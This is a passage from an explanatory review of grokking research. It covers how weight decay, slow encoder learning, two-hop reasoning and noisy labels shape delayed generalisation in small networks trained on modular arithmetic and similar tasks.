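If weight decay removes the memorising component, doubling the decay should halve the delay, as in the worked example. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports a test of this on networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together. On addition, they reached 90% test accuracy after about 98,000 steps with a decay of 0.1, 45,000 with 0.2, 28,000 with 0.3 and 16,000 with 0.5. The number of steps multiplied by the decay stays between 8,100 and 9,800, so the rule holds fairly well in this range. With a decay of 1, the networks took 13,000 steps, longer than the rule predicts. Without decay, they never generalised.

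Truong and colleagues, who had measured how fast the weights shrink, also took six networks that had fitted their training set and either switched off weight decay or held the weight norm constant. None of these networks generalised, while all three unaltered ones did. Decay was therefore necessary in that set-up, but a smaller norm was not sufficient, because the weights also had to change direction by about 47 degrees.

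Other studies also found that weight decay helps only within a limited range. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks with about 12,000 parameters were trained on addition modulo 10. Without decay, 20% of them grokked, compared with 90% at a decay of 0.1 and none at 1. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used addition modulo 31, no run grokked without decay, every run with a decay of up to 0.003 did, and at 0.01 the networks could not fit their training set. The best value depends heavily on the training method. Manir and Rupa found that it was 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW, 5,000 times the best value for a simpler network trained by plain gradient descent.

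The efficiency account relies on weight decay, so the 20% of networks that grokked without it are a problem. Varma and colleagues call this reliance their biggest limitation, and suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect. Earlier theory offers some support for this suggestion. In networks whose logits scale up uniformly with their weights, training past a perfect fit tends to increase the margin on the training set relative to the weight norm. This ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, and it can rise even as the weights grow.

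In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, networks grokked without weight decay once the researchers prevented rounding errors. Their weights grew, so grokking does not require shrinking weights. Prieto and colleagues instead attribute the delay to the fact that, after a perfect fit, most of each update scales up all the logits. In the worked example, this would turn leads of 2 and 6 into 4 and 12 and leave the wrong answer ahead. In the output layers, the alignment between the updates and this scaling direction reached 0.9, where 1 means an identical direction. Weight decay pulls the weights back along the same direction, and once the two forces balance, the remaining updates can change which answer is ahead.

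On both accounts, the network generalises when the ratio between the two components changes. They differ on whether decay changes it by penalising the less efficient component or by cancelling the scaling. Ungrokking supports the first account, because scaling doesn't explain why removing training examples brings memorisation back. The runs without decay support the second, at least as an explanation of the delay. Both effects could occur in the same network.

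### What happens after a perfect fit

Many different settings of the weights fit a training set perfectly. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with very weak weight decay has two stages. The network first reaches a good fit almost as if there were no decay. After a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, it starts to drift through other settings that fit equally well, reducing the norm of its weights.

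*The Geometry of Grokking* reaches the same conclusion and includes a simple example. A model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Starting from (−1, 1), the model reaches roughly (0, 2) within ten steps, at which point it gives 10 as the answer to 3 + 5.

Rewriting the output shows that part of this model is already correct:

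w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = s(x₁ + x₂) + d(x₂ − x₁), where s = (w₁ + w₂)/2 and d = (w₂ − w₁)/2

At weights (0, 2), both s and d equal 1. For 3 + 5, the first term adds correctly and gives 8, while the second adds an error of 2. On the training example, x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the second term is zero and the loss has no effect on d. Weight decay shrinks d over a few hundred steps until the weights are close to (1, 1) and the whole model adds correctly. The simplification in the worked example is almost exactly true here, since only decay acts on d, the wrong part, while the loss keeps s, the right part, close to 1.

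Boursier and colleagues observed a similar process in a larger problem. They trained a model to fill in a 20 × 20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The true table was a sum of three simple patterns. The model soon fitted the known entries using many patterns. Much later, all but three of these faded, and the remaining three approached the true ones.

But the proofs don't cover the usual experiments on modular addition. *The Geometry of Grokking* assumes a squared-error loss, and Boursier and colleagues assume that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. Under cross-entropy, the weights would instead grow without bound once the network fits its training set.

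The proofs also don't guarantee that a lower norm improves the answers, as Boursier and colleagues point out. It does in the two-weight example because addition treats both inputs equally. If the true rule had been "double the second number", the model would have been right with weights (0, 2), and weight decay would have made it wrong.

How size is measured also matters. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, studied linear models with far more coefficients than training examples, where most of the true coefficients were zero. They built a family of penalties that differ only in one number, κ. In the limit of very large problems, the model recovers the true coefficients when κ is below 1, but does no better than a model with all its coefficients set to zero when κ is above 1. It fits the training data perfectly in both cases. Whether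 the generalising solution has the lower penalty thus depends on how well the penalty suits the task.

### When noise hides a feature that the network has learned

Gning and Dohmatob showed that a memorising component can fade without weight decay. Their model outputs the sum of a core term, θy, and a noise term, z·w. Since θ is positive from the start of training, the core term alone generalises at time zero.

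The coefficient θ is the product εuv, where u and v are learned weights and ε is the strength of the core feature. When ε is small, θ grows slowly, while the noise weights w quickly fit most of the training labels. As θ rises towards 1, it accounts for more of each label and leaves less for the noise weights to fit. These weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ because this lowers the training error.

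This works only if there are fewer noise features than training examples. Otherwise the noise weights can fit every label exactly, no error remains to increase θ, and test accuracy stays at chance. If the number of noise features is only slightly below the number of examples, the noise weights are very large and still hide the core feature's effect long after the network has learned most of it.

With 400 examples and 395 noise features, the formulas of Gning and Dohmatob give a test accuracy of only about 54% when θ has reached half its final value. Accuracy reaches 95% when θ is about 0.94. If θ starts at 0.01, it takes about 1.6 times as long to reach that value as to reach the halfway point. With 360 noise features, a θ of 0.83 is enough for 95% accuracy.

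Weight decay makes the delay longer in this model, and too much of it keeps test accuracy below the target for good. With 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, a decay of 0.001 kept the network from ever reaching 95%. This happens because the generalising component is less efficient than the noise weights. To bring θ to 1, u and v must each grow to about 10, giving a squared norm of 200, whereas the noise weights that fit most of the labels have a squared norm of only about 9. The generalising component takes over only because the noise weights cannot fit all the labels. The conditions that Varma and colleagues identified are therefore sufficient for grokking, as they claimed, but not necessary.

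## Can one step of an algorithm be learned long before the next?

If a network's algorithm has several steps, an early step may produce the right result before a later step has learned to use it. The network can then get unseen questions wrong even when no memorised logits outweigh correct ones.

Suppose a task has two possible answers, "odd" and "even", and the early layers turn every question into two numbers. The first number is +1 when the answer is "odd" and −1 when it is "even". The second follows the same pattern on the training questions but is random on all others. If the final layer relies mainly on the second number, the network answers every training question correctly but only about half of the rest. The early layers have already learned their step, and only the final layer still has to change.

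### Encoder and readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, looked for this situation by splitting networks at the last layer. The encoder, which is everything before that layer, turns a question x into a list of numbers, φ(x). The readout, a matrix W, turns this list into logits, so the network's output is Wφ(x). The researchers used three main measures to track both parts during training.

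A linear probe is a new readout fitted to the encoder's outputs on the training questions, like Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's stand-in final layer. If the probe does better on unseen questions than the network's own readout, the encoder already supplies information that the network's readout does not use correctly. Strong weight decay made it hard for the probe to succeed by memorising.

Critical dimension measures how easily a readout could tell the answers apart. Each φ(x) is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points for one answer form a cloud. The researchers project the clouds for two answers onto a random space with fewer dimensions and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds stay separable at least half the time. A low value means that many different readouts would work,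 not only a precisely tuned one. Chou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a formula for two oval clouds. In one case, the best direction for telling the clouds apart gives 97.7% accuracy however broad they are. A direction 60° away gives 97% if the clouds are narrow, but only 59% if they are 25 times as broad.

Kernel alignment measures how closely two tables match. One, the kernel, records how similar the encoder outputs φ(x) are for every pair of questions, and the other marks the pairs that share an answer. If the tables match closely, questions with the same answer have similar encoder outputs, and a new readout would learn quickly at first. If the match is closer for training questions than for unseen ones, updates to the readout will help more on the training questions.

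### How early does the encoder improve?

Chou and colleagues trained a simple feed-forward network and a transformer on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, composing rearrangements of five objects, and sparse parity with 40 values, three of which mattered. The training sets held 40 to 60% of the possible pairs for the first two tasks, and 1,000 or 1,200 examples for the third. They counted grokking as starting when test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum or, for sparse parity, when test accuracy itself passed 60%.

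In all six combinations of task and network, the critical dimension had begun to fall before grokking started. Roughly 20 to 80% of its total fall on training questions had happened by then, as had 5 to 50% of its fall on unseen questions. The encoder was therefore improving while the network still got nearly all unseen arithmetic questions wrong. But at the low end of the range, almost all the improvement on unseen questions came during or after the rise in test accuracy. These percentages include changes from before the network had fitted its training set. They are averages over three random starts, and the sparse-parity transformer clearly grokked from only one of them.

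Between fitting and grokking, kernel alignment was typically much higher on training questions than on unseen ones, and the gap closed as test accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout adapts to the training set before the encoder's features are good enough for unseen questions. But kernel alignment depends only on the encoder's outputs, not on the readout's weights. A gap therefore means that the encoder was also still handling training questions better than unseen ones, so it had not finished its own step. The gap was much smaller in networks that generalised without delay, but in most of those comparisons the researchers had changed both the amount of training data and other settings, so it is hard to tell what narrowed it.

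We need a probe's accuracy on unseen questions to tell when the encoder generalises, because critical dimension and alignment don't measure accuracy. In the networks of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, the probe's accuracy passed 90% well before the networks' own accuracy did.

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) fitted probes to transformers of five sizes, each learning eight tasks at once. One task was to find the remainder after division by 7, 11 or 13. In the last saved copy before a network's accuracy reached 50% and stayed there, the probes scored 79 to 82% and the networks scored 46 to 50%.

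That difference may overstate the probes' lead, because Billa scored the probes on each character of the answer but counted a network as right only if the whole answer was correct. The same applies to two-digit addition, where the probes scored 75 to 84% and the networks 29 to 49%. Those answers can have three characters, and a network that got each character right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get only 51% of three-character answers completely right. Billa generated new questions throughout training, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise and the delay was not grokking.

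### A switch from fixed to changing features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking is a transition from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the encoder's features stay close to their random starting values, and the network fits the data mostly by adjusting its readout. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. On this account, a network groks when it first fits the training set with its initial features, which suit the task badly, and only later starts to improve them. Kumar and colleagues developed the theory for a two-layer network that learns a polynomial.

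Under a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, the critical dimension should stay level until grokking starts and then drop. Chou and colleagues found that it fell gradually instead. They propose that the network learns at two speeds from the start, with the encoder slower than the readout, rather than switching from lazy to rich learning.

This revises the account but doesn't overturn it, because features that change slowly are still close to fixed, and in both versions the delay ends once the encoder is good enough. These experiments are also hard to match to the theory, because Chou and colleagues contradict themselves about the scale of the network's output, which controls laziness. They write in one appendix that a larger scale makes training richer and in another that it makes training lazier.

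### Why they consider the MNIST case an artefact

The encoder can get worse during the delay. In 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and starting from unusually large weights. Chou and colleagues repeated this with starting weights six times the normal size. Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so training was making the encoder worse. The readout was also overfitting, since the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe.

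With normal starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues therefore attribute the delayed generalisation to a badly fitted readout on top of a deteriorating encoder. They also note that test accuracy ended at about 80%, while a support vector machine, an older method, reaches nearly 98% on MNIST. The comparison is fair only if both methods learned from the same 1,000 images.

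The late rise in test accuracy did happen, so calling it an "artefact" is a judgement about the training recipe. But unlike in the arithmetic tasks, the encoder was not steadily improving while the network's test accuracy stayed low. Jeffares and van der Schaar noted that most other reports of grokking outside arithmetic also relied on large starting weights, so those reports may need the same check.

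### Questions that need two facts

When researchers split a network at its last layer, the second step is a single matrix. The second step has more to do when a question combines two facts. To work out when Barack's wife was born, a network must first find Michelle and then her year of birth. Each lookup is called a hop, and Michelle is the bridge between them.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied such questions with invented facts. They created 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, 40,000 facts in all. The training set included every fact by itself, along with two-hop questions that combined only 95% of the facts (the practised facts). Training never combined the remaining 5% (the isolated facts) with any other fact.

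An eight-layer transformer fitted this training set after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of the unseen two-hop questions about practised facts. Its accuracy on these questions came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. It made no progress on questions that combined two isolated facts, even after two million steps.

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a network's output matrix to a vector from a middle layer to see which word scores highest. The bridge was prominent in layer 5 from the time the network had fitted its training set. They then replaced the layer 5 vector with one from a different question. This hardly affected the final answer before grokking, but the effect grew considerably during grokking. They concluded that the network had first memorised its two-hop answers and then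 gradually formed the second hop in its upper layers.

Training teaches the first hop directly, which makes the early appearance of the bridge less surprising. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer of this kind reads from left to right, so its internal state after "Barack's wife" is the same whether or not more words follow. "Barack's wife" is also a training question by itself, with the answer "Michelle", so for these facts the first hop is recall rather than generalisation. Ye and colleagues found that a network could also learn from two-hop questions alone, but took longer to generalise.

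Even when researchers can decode the bridge entity, the network may be unable to use it. In a similar set-up, Ye and colleagues could decode the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases while the network was still only memorising. They then moved its vector from one question into another. If the upper layers could use the vector, the network should have answered the second question as if it were about the transplanted entity, but at this stage it almost never did. The network represented the same entity with quite different vectors in different questions. As those vectors became more alike, accuracy on unseen two-hop questions rose.

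In larger networks, or with three hops, the vectors became consistent early and accuracy improved only gradually afterwards. Ye and colleagues infer that the network still had to learn how to use the bridge. This is better evidence than the logit lens provides that the first step was ready before the second, because a later layer could use a consistent vector.

### Does grokking create the path?

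He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that grokking does not create the path through the bridge. They used the same kind of data but a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. Unlike the standard design, it eventually learns to combine isolated facts, so they could study grokking on those facts.

The network fitted its training set after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens began to show the correct bridge consistently for questions about isolated facts. The network could reliably turn the bridge into the right answer only after about a million steps in total. It had therefore learned the first hop some 700,000 steps before it could reliably answer these questions.

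He and colleagues then trained a network with extra two-hop questions. Each extra question paired an isolated fact with a practised one, and the isolated facts appeared in both positions. The test questions combined two isolated facts, which none of the extra questions did. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer to a test question came with the correct bridge in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same path. In their view, the network builds this path early for the practised facts, and grokking slowly brings the isolated facts into it.

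This conflicts less with the earlier claim than it appears to, because the two teams studied grokking on different questions. Wang and colleagues saw the second hop form while their network was learning to combine practised facts, with 7.2 or 9 two-hop training questions per practised fact. He and colleagues used 18. When Wang and colleagues also used 18, their network reached 96.7% on unseen questions about practised facts before it had finished fitting its training set. The path for practised facts was therefore probably in place before the grokking that He and colleagues studied began. Grokking may have created the path in one experiment and extended it to more facts in the other.

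The claim that the paths are identical also relies on the logit lens, which can show that a bridge is present but not that the network uses it. Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the bridge matters. They added questions with isolated facts only in the second position. Test accuracy still rose late, but the correct answers no longer came with the correct bridge. They call this "fake" grokking.

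They then taught the networks 2,000 new facts. Networks that had the path could often use a new fact immediately in the first hop, but not in the second. The "fake" grokkers did not learn to combine new facts with old ones.

### Why the second hop is harder

In a standard transformer, the two hops take place in different layers, and each needs its own copy of the facts. Wang and colleagues argue that training does not reward the network for storing an isolated fact in the upper layers, where the second hop would need it. Ye and colleagues tested this by leaving certain facts out of the second hop in all training questions. The network then failed whenever a question required one of those facts in the second hop, although it could still use them in the first.

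In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one fixed matrix could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did on questions that ask for a single fact. On these questions, the lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to pass it on. The matrix worked much less well on two-hop questions, where the upper layers must combine the bridge with the second half of the question.

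Two changes largely fixed the failure. In the first, Zhang and colleagues retrained only the upper layers on isolated facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on two-hop questions, although the retraining included no such questions.

In the second, they built a network that runs the same four layers twice, so both hops can use the same stored facts. Accuracy had been near chance whenever the second hop needed an isolated fact. It rose to 97% when only the second fact was isolated and to 84% when both were. The similarity between the bridge's vector and the one the network forms when the same entity appears in a question also rose, from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means the same direction.

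A theorem in *Feature Resemblance* (2026) supports this explanation for a simplified transformer. Even after the model has learned both hops separately, it cannot combine them if the first hop's output is nearly at right angles to the input the second hop requires. Training examples that map the bridge entity to itself align the two, and the model then answers two-hop questions perfectly.

### Learning the steps in separate networks

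This mismatch does not arise if separate networks learn the steps and pass ordinary digits between them. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* describes a test of this on the task (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible questions. Every network had about 12,000 parameters. One network learned multiplication modulo 10 and another learned addition modulo 10, each from 80 examples. The multiplier ran twice and passed both results to the adder. For comparison, a single network learned the whole task from 160 examples.

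Besides the division of labour, the specialists had the advantage of training examples that included the intermediate results. In a control that removed this difference, another single network learned from the same 160 complete questions, but with answers that spelled out both products before the final sum. A run counted as successful if accuracy on held-out questions reached 70%.

| Set-up | Weight decay 0.01: successes, mean accuracy | Weight decay 0.1: successes, mean accuracy |
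|---|---|---|
| Single network, final answer only | 0 of 10, 20% | 0 of 10, 21% |
| Single network, all steps written out | 0 of 10, 27% | 0 of 10, 31% |
| Two specialists | 4 of 10, 70% | 10 of 10, 89% |

The control network got both products right on only 31% of held-out questions, so seeing the intermediate results was not enough. The paper attributes the difference to coverage, since 160 examples are 1.6% of the full task, but 80 examples are 80% of the 100 possible questions in each smaller task. With 3,000 examples, a single network succeeded at the full task in all ten runs.

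This experiment shows that a set of examples too small for learning the whole task can be large enough for learning its steps. It doesn't show which of the two steps a single network would learn first, because the specialists were trained separately.

Some of the adders, however, had not learned addition in general. In one run, the pipeline was right on 97% of the questions whose final sum was among the adder's training examples, but on only 10% of the others. That adder had largely memorised those examples. The 97% also suggests that the multiplier was almost always right, even on products it had not practised. In another run the two figures were 98% and 99%, so its adder had learned the rule. A pipeline could pass the 70% threshold with either kind of adder, because the adder's training examples covered most of the sums it would meet.

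## Can a correct part stay hidden for good?

In most of the networks described so far, the correct part eventually determined the output, either because the memorised logits shrank or because a later step improved. Wrong training labels can prevent this, because a network can't fit them without a memorising component.

Suppose the training set labels 60 + 70 modulo 113 as 45 instead of 17. If the generalising component puts 17 ahead by 2, the memorising component must put 45 ahead by more than 2 to fit the label. On correctly labelled questions, both components put the same answer ahead, so weight decay can shrink the memorising one with little effect on the training loss. On a mislabelled question, they conflict, and shrinking the memorising component raises the loss, so that component may persist for as long as training continues. If its output also overrides correct answers on unseen questions,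 T_full is infinite even though T_part is finite.

### Networks that fit wrong labels and still generalise

A memorising component doesn't always spoil the answers to unseen questions. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 500 neurons on half of all pairs in addition modulo 97, and assigned random labels to 35% of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the networks fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still answered nearly all unseen questions correctly.

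The network's neurons fell into two groups. In one, each neuron's weights followed a wave of a single frequency, as the rotation algorithm requires, while in the other they had no such pattern. When the researchers deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the least wave-like, accuracy on the mislabelled pairs fell while test accuracy stayed high. When they started with the most wave-like neurons, test accuracy fell and the network still reproduced the wrong labels.

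Weight decay changed the outcome. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports a similar range of outcomes with 10% wrong labels and 80% of the pairs in the training set. The two studies used different training methods, so only the order of the values can be compared.

| Outcome | Weight decay, Doshi and colleagues | Weight decay, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the wrong labels, fails on unseen questions | not at these settings | 0 |
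| Fits the wrong labels, right on unseen questions | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Fits some wrong labels, right on unseen questions | 5 | not reported |
| Ignores the wrong labels, right on unseen questions | 15 | 0.0005 |
| Fails on both | 20 | 0.001 |

In the 2023 experiments, the networks that ended up ignoring the wrong labels first reached nearly 100% accuracy on both training and test data. They then unlearned the wrong labels and gave the true answers to the mislabelled questions, so their training accuracy fell to about 65%. A network can therefore generalise before its memorising component fades.

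When Doshi and colleagues trained networks with far more wrong labels or far less data, the networks fitted every label but did no better than guessing on unseen questions. Such a network could still contain a correct part, and later studies looked for one.

### Filtering the weights of each neuron

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a correct part in networks trained on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% wrong labels. The training set contained half of all pairs, and the researchers drew each wrong label at random from the 112 wrong answers. The networks had one hidden layer of between 17 and 4,097 neurons and trained for 200,000 epochs, usually with a weight decay of 0.1.

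A training set with 80% wrong labels still contains a lot of information about the rule. It has about 56 pairs for each possible sum. About 11 of these have the correct label, while the other 45 are spread across 112 wrong labels, so each wrong label appears less than once on average.

Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights: one for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. Given a question, the neuron adds the weights for the two numbers and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. It then multiplies the result by its answer weights, which gives its contribution to the logits. Frequency filtering changes these lists as follows:

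1. Find the largest wave in the Fourier transform of the neuron's answer weights.
2. Delete all the other waves from the answer weights.
3. Keep only the same frequency in the two lists of input weights.
4. Repeat this for every neuron and build a network from the filtered weights.
5. Build a second network, the residual network, from the deleted waves.

When 80% of the labels were wrong, the filtered network reached near-perfect test accuracy, although memorised labels heavily corrupted the original network's answers. The residual network still reproduced most of the wrong labels but contributed little on unseen questions.

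The filter relies on knowing that waves suit this task, but it doesn't supply the rule itself, because it doesn't choose the phases of the waves. For a neuron to favour the correct answer, the phase of its answer weights must equal the sum of the phases of its two lists of input weights. Otherwise different neurons favour different answers, and their contributions largely cancel. Liu and Lu found that the phases approximately satisfied this relation, though less closely when more labels were wrong. The relation must have come from training, because the filter doesn't enforce it.

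Another test needed no Fourier transform. After training, the researchers replaced ReLU with its mirror image, which outputs the size of a negative total and replaces a positive one with zero. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the mislabelled pairs fell. The two functions can be written as

ReLU(x) = (|x| + x)/2 and mirror image(x) = (|x| − x)/2

They share the term |x|/2 and differ only in the sign of x/2. The rule therefore depends mainly on |x|/2, whereas memorising the wrong labels also requires x/2.

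Liu and Lu used one random start by default, but Swaroop got a similar result with 15. Swaroop trained the networks on addition modulo 97 with 30% of the pairs, and 30% of the labels were wrong. The networks answered only 0.40% of unseen questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. After Swaroop rebuilt them from perfect waves with the same frequencies and phases, they answered 95.8% correctly. Swaroop also applied the same procedure to random weights and concluded that it had not biased the result.

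"Hidden for good" here means hidden until training stopped. Swaroop ended each run after 50,000 steps without improvement, or after 500,000 steps in total. Neither study proves that the rule would stay hidden however long training continued. Liu and Lu also found that once networks were large enough to fit all the labels, wider ones generalised better, so a rule hidden in one network may reach the output of a wider one.

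The filtered network is also not a parallel part in the strict sense, because its logits and the residual network's don't add up to the original logits. Suppose the filtered weights give a neuron a total of 2, while the deleted waves contribute −3. The original neuron has a total of −1 and outputs zero, but the filtered neuron outputs 2. Filtering thus shows that the weights contain a working version of the rule, but not that the original network computes the correct logits and then adds larger wrong ones, as in the worked example of 60 + 70.

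The evidence from transformers is weaker. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the final matrix of a transformer trained with wrong labels. Accuracy on the mislabelled pairs fell from 100% to 36.8%, but test accuracy rose only from 76.8% to 87.8%.

### Why selecting whole neurons recovers less

Liu and Lu also tried to recover the rule by selecting neurons, without changing their weights. They ranked the neurons by how wave-like their answer weights were, or by strength, a score based on the largest weights in each of the neuron's three lists. They then kept however many top-ranked neurons gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled questions.

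Keeping only selected neurons helped when few labels were wrong, but much less than filtering did, even though the selection used correct answers to extra questions and the filter did not. When the researchers also filtered the selected neurons, test accuracy was still well below what they got by filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have contained a useful part of the rule.

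The answer weights can be arranged in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each frequency. Selecting neurons keeps or deletes whole rows, while filtering keeps one cell in every row. The key-frequency filter that Nanda and colleagues used comes closer to keeping a few whole columns. In Liu and Lu's networks with 513 or more neurons, each of the 56 possible frequencies was the strongest in at least one neuron, so deleting columns would have removed some of the rule.

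Suppose a neuron has one wave of size 1 that belongs to the rule, and 55 others of size 0.5 that help store wrong labels. The useful wave makes up only about 7% of the sum of the squared sizes, so the neuron looks like a memorising one. Filtering separates the useful wave from the other 55, whereas deleting or keeping the whole neuron removes or keeps them all together.

Losing many such neurons matters because the rule depends on large numbers of them. Swaroop built networks for addition modulo 97 from perfect cosine waves, without any training. The networks were right on 4% of questions with 16 neurons, 37% with 64, 75% with 128 and 98% with 256. A small set of perfect neurons can fail because each neuron also adds terms that favour wrong answers, and these terms cancel only when the network combines many neurons.

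The successful pruning by Doshi and colleagues is consistent with this. Their network already answered unseen questions correctly, so pruning only had to remove the memorised labels without damaging the rule. The network used separate groups of neurons for memorising and for applying the rule, and 35% of its labels were wrong rather than 80%. They too stressed that the generalising neurons carry out the computation collectively.

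A practical advantage of selecting neurons by strength score is that it doesn't require assuming that waves matter. This method improved test accuracy on modular multiplication, where weights that follow the rule don't form simple waves in the input numbers. Ranking neurons by how wave-like they were gave no noticeable improvement on that task.

### When hidden generalisation peaks

For images, researchers know of no algorithm to look for in the weights, so they use probes instead. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained image classifiers with up to 100% of the labels drawn at random. For each label, their main probe takes the training images with that label, including the mislabelled ones, and finds the directions in which a hidden layer's outputs for them vary. It then gives a new image the label whose directions best fit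 the layer's output for that image.

In one test, the researchers replaced 80% of the labels with random ones. This changed about 72% of all the labels, because some random labels matched the originals. On MNIST, the probe was right on over 80% of test images and the network on 34%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the figures were about 75% and 25%.

In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) applied probes to copies of the network saved throughout training. In most set-ups, the probe's and the network's accuracy rose together and peaked early. The network's accuracy then fell sharply as it fitted the wrong labels, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers fell less and levelled off. This differs from grokking, in which a part computes correctly before the whole network does. Here the network had already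 generalised to some extent, and its hidden layers kept more of this ability than its output did.

Some of the probe's success doesn't depend on training. With 80% of the labels redrawn, the main probe did better on an untrained MNIST network than on the trained one. The random starting layers already preserved enough of the image for the probe to work, so the gap between 80% and 34% is poor evidence that training had built a hidden rule. At lower noise levels, the probe consistently did better on trained networks.

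A simpler probe, which uses one direction per label, gives stronger evidence. It did better on trained networks than on untrained ones in all but one case. When Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the network's readout with these directions late in training, test accuracy rose in most set-ups without any retraining. Accuracy on the training labels dropped to roughly the share that were correct, so the new readout no longer reproduced the wrong ones. An exception was ResNet-18, a more modern design, in which the later layers held no better information than the network already used.

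The researchers also replaced the readout at epoch 40 and then resumed training on the same labels. In many of these single runs, test accuracy fell again, though usually not as far as in an unaltered network. So a correct part that reaches the output can become hidden again if the training labels still reward memorisation.

### Wrong answers that depend on the correct computation

A hidden rule can also help the network produce its memorised mistakes. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on two-hop questions, with 5% of the training examples mislabelled. The networks learned the wrong labels and still answered almost all unseen questions correctly. The correct answer was hidden only on the mislabelled training questions.

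For addition, the researchers looked only at the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000, the network gave the true digit for nearly all the mislabelled questions, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it gradually switched to the wrong labels. Liu and Lu's networks instead fitted the wrong labels slightly before the correct ones and generalised much later.

Once the addition network had memorised the wrong labels, Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the mislabelled questions. At layer 2, the highest-scoring digit was the true one about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. By layer 3, it was the true one close to 0% of the time and the memorised one close to 100%. The network was therefore still working out many of the correct answers before replacing them.

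To test whether the wrong answers depended on this computation, the researchers took the two-hop questions and removed from a layer the information about the bridge entity that a linear probe could detect. This made the memorised wrong answers substantially less likely, even though a network that had memorised the final answer could in principle look it up from the question alone. The removal did more damage to the correct answers to unseen questions.

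The addition network memorised wrong answers through small exceptions to its neurons' existing response patterns. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. Its output for 3536 + 4028, which is 7,564, was 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 after the network had learned the wrong answer 6108. The neuron's overall pattern on other questions stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the earlier outputs of a whole upper layer, the network lost much of its ability to reproduce the wrong labels but still answered unseen questions correctly.

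Liu and Lu's residual networks reproduced most wrong labels without the waves that carried the rule, so memorisation depended much less on the rule in those networks. This may be because a network with a single hidden layer has no later layer that could alter the rule's result.

This dependence also complicates tests that delete the generalising component, such as the excluded loss. In a network like those of Du and colleagues, deleting that component could raise the loss because the memorised answers would stop working, even if the component itself had not been producing the training answers.

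## Does giving a network the right part at the start remove the delay?

Most of the experiments so far observed a part as it developed, or deleted it after training. Observation can't show that the part causes the rise in test accuracy, even if the part becomes correct first, because both could result from something else, such as shrinking weights. Putting the part into an untrained network tests for causation. If the delay is the time needed to form that part, a network that starts with it should generalise almost immediately, and an equally large change of another kind should have little effect.

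Some researchers have copied the part from a network that had already generalised, and others have calculated it from the task before training. Both approaches can nearly eliminate the delay on small algorithmic tasks. It is harder to show that the delay in ordinary networks is the time they take to learn the same part.

### Copying the connections of a finished network

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, holds that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that can learn the task well by itself. This subnetwork is the winning ticket. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, looked for such tickets in networks that had grokked:

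1. Train the full network until it generalises.
2. Rank its weights by absolute size and mark the smallest, usually 60%, for deletion. The resulting list of weights to keep or delete is the mask.
3. Go back to the original starting weights. Set the marked ones to zero and leave the others at their starting values.
4. Train this reduced network, holding the deleted weights at zero.

Suppose one weight grew from 0.3 to 1.2 in the first run, and another shrank from 0.4 to 0.01. In the second run, the first weight starts at 0.3 again and the second stays at zero. The second network therefore starts with the pattern of connections found in the first run, but none of the trained values.

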